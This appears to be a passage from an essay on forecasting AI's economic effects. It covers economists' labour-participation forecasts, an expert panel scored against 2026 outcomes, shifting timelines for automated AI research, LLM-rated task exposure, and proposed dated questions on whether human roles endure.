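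The economists were much less sure than their medians suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that their typical 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress was 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%, which is far below any rate in modern American records.

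The respondents may also not have fully absorbed the rapid scenario. The economists expected office and analytical jobs to make up about the same share of the labour force in 2050 as today, even after AI had surpassed people at most of that work. They expected manual and industrial jobs to shrink to 8%, and care and service jobs to grow to 57%. The growth in care makes sense if customers want a person to provide it. The stable share of office jobs is harder to explain, unless firms need many people to check and sign off on work.

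The sample also has limits. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but few took part. Only two of the participating economists came from a list of especially well-known economists, and participants were younger and more likely to be European than the people invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this on economists' forecasts with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts by cause. They concluded that the economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive.

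A simplified example shows why that can happen. Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55% after rapid progress and 59% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, roughly the survey's lower and upper quartiles. Their overall forecasts are then 58.7% and 58.2%, about half a percentage point apart. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance and still expect 59% otherwise, but one expects 45% after rapid progress and the other 61%. Their overall forecasts are then 57.0% and 59.3%, more than four times as far apart.

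If this is right, better AI won't settle the argument about jobs by itself, because two economists could see the same AI pass every test and still disagree about how many people would work. The economists' written reasons support this, since those who expected modest effects mostly cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity, along with trade wars, ageing and shortages of power and chips.

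The decomposition has a weakness because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the longest forecasts are for 2050. An economist who expects superhuman AI in 2035 has to put most of the probability on the slower scenarios and then predict large effects from them. The method would count this expectation about AI as a view about economics. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' sets of answers also implied impossible distributions for the slower scenarios.

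### A panel that can already be scored

All of those forecasts are for 2030 or later, but a related project has produced some for dates that have already passed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of a regular survey that began in June 2025. The respondents are 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

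The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

AI reached this milestone in 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial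 suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude's contribution clearly counts as substantial help. The proof was about 17 million lines of code. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisations behind the Lean proof checker and its library declared their "full confidence" that it was correct (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

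A common way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, so lower is better. The median expert's 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. The most confident quarter score below 0.04 and the most doubtful quarter above 0.49, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The median forecast therefore did fairly well on whether it would happen, but badly on when. With an equal chance every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and most experts presumably thought the later years more likely. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, had given it 7% by the end of 2027. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median predicted date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

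Todd scored a range of forecasts from the past 18 months, including several from the panel.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by length | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
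| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on employment and GDP | Nothing large by now (most forecasters) | Nothing large |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but only a little. Someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd graded his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to include. But his main conclusion doesn't depend much on that choice, because the errors on FrontierMath and the prize problems are so large.

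His account fits the older record in one way. Many of the forecasters who wrongly expected AI to improve slowly also expected the economy to carry on much as before, and so far they have been right about the economy.

### How much work people do with AI

The panel's forecast for use at work is harder to score. The median expert expected people in the United States to use generative AI in 18% of working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. The estimate for November 2024 was 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The panel had seen an earlier figure of 2%, so the median expert was predicting a ninefold rise from that figure.

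The latest figure is Todd's 5.7% for the end of 2025. The share will reach about 13% by the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 26% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The forecast of 18% lies between these two projections, and the starting figure is too uncertain a basis for choosing between them. The economists in the study by Karger and colleagues expected 10.1% in 2030, which already looks low.

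Many more people use AI than these shares suggest, because most use it for only a small part of the day. Dominski and colleagues report survey data from August 2025 to May 2026 covering 143 occupations. On average, 45% of workers in an occupation used generative AI at work, with a range of 5% to 87%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Their answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain of moderate progress could have answered 23% by expecting about a quarter of the others to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

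### The newest dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

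The group's dates have moved a great deal, first later and then earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. In August the group said little had changed.

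The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November, after METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even on its most aggressive settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up research as much as they think METR's findings imply.

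They reached the new date in several ways. One method extended the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line, and another extended the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. Most results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods are not fully independent, because several use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic. Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence behind either source.

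Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years, now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also discusses many sceptics.

The definition of a forecast's threshold matters as much as the date for people's roles. Lifland and colleagues say AI has reached the superhuman level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This comparison leaves out whether a person working with the machines would still add something, as people did in chess for years after Deep Blue. A company could pass the threshold in 2027 and still employ researchers to choose the direction. The forecast for white-collar work is more threatening, but it too is about ability, and it includes no date for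 when a court would accept a machine's signature or a firm would dismiss its accountants.

### Who rated the human advantage

The study by Dominski and colleagues follows the human advantage through four stages of AI: the machine learning that existed before chatbots, then chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Its ratings came from the AI models mentioned earlier (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so it may be no better as evidence than a forecast.

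For each task the score is

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

where A is the percentage of the task's time that AI could save, B is the percentage it could complete alone, and C is the percentage on which people keep an advantage. If AI could save 60% of the time, complete half the work alone and leave people ahead on 20%, the task would score 63. The average across occupations rose from about 12 at the first stage to 27, 36 and 45. Chatbots and reasoning models took the most from the human advantage, while agents added most to what AI could complete alone.

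The models produced all of these subjective capability ratings in 2026, from written descriptions of each stage. Nobody measured the human advantage in 2022 and again in 2026. The models' ratings agreed closely on which occupations were more exposed, but less on how much had changed. GPT's scores were the highest for the first stage and the lowest for the last, while Claude's were the reverse. A language model could also misjudge what a nurse knows by touch, or why a client trusts an adviser.

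Some outside evidence supports the scores. Across 141 occupations, the rise in an occupation's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of its workers who said they used AI. This makes the ranking of occupations believable, but gives little reason to trust the average of 45 as a measure of how far machines have come. Extending the trend line to 100 to predict a date would be a mistake.

When Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with employment up to June 2026, they again found large changes in capability but small changes in total jobs. Overall employment did not fall detectably in the occupations whose scores rose most. Employment of workers under 30 did fall, as described earlier, by about 8% for each extra 12 points or so that an occupation's score rose. Most of that fall was among young people without a degree, although public worry has centred on graduates.

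### Why permanence can't be confirmed

Simon's prediction was useful because it had a date, so people could check whether it came true. Predictions without dates are harder to test. If a country replaced its judges with machines, the claim that people will always be judges would be false there, but no number of years with human judges could prove it. The claim that machines will one day take over every role could come true, but nobody can ever show it to be false, because its defenders can always ask for more time.

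The survival of a role is some evidence that it is permanent, though often not much. Suppose someone thinks a role is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and that a temporary role would have a 20% chance of ending in any decade. If the role survives for thirty years, the chance that it is permanent rises from 50% to 66%. If a temporary role would have only a 2% chance of ending in any decade, the chance that the role is permanent rises to just 52% after thirty years.

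A role's survival also counts as evidence only if the role has been tested. Human judges have lasted for thousands of years, but for nearly all that time no machine could replace them. For a status-based role, the useful evidence begins when a machine can do the work as well and more cheaply, and people have to decide whether they still want a person to do it.

Dated questions can supply that evidence. The ones below are examples, and the dates and thresholds are open to argument.

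| Question | What it tests | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Will US labour-force participation be below 59% in January 2030? | Whether most people can live from work | About 62% |
| Will US workers receive less than half of output in 2035? | The same | About 55% in 2025 |
| Will an agent achieve three-quarters of the possible gain on *Continual Learning Bench* by the end of 2028? | Temporal continuity | About a quarter, for the best system tested |
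| Will a leading AI company run its research for six months with nobody choosing the projects, by the end of 2029? | Strategic direction | People still choose the goals |
| Will a robot complete 90% of ordinary chores in homes it has never seen, without remote help, by the end of 2030? | Physical-world synchronisation | The best simulated robot completes 48% of chores it has trained on |
| Will Delaware let a company have no human directors by 2035? | Accountability | The law requires a human being |
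| Will any country let software give the final judgment in a contested criminal trial by 2035? | Legitimacy | China's highest court forbids it, however good the technology |

A "yes" to either of the first two questions would not show that people had permanently lost their place, because participation could also fall if people became rich enough to stop working. Anyone asking these questions should also record how many people outside the labour force want a job. The last two questions should be paired with one about whether machines can do the work. If Delaware still requires human directors in 2035 but no machine can run a company, the requirement will be untested. Its survival would be much more significant if machines were running companies well elsewhere.

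The question about trials also needs a rule for judges who sign whatever the software drafts. If a country keeps its human judges but they change only one draft in ten thousand, forecasters on both sides will say they were right. The question's writers could prevent this by setting in advance how many errors planted in the drafts the judges must catch.
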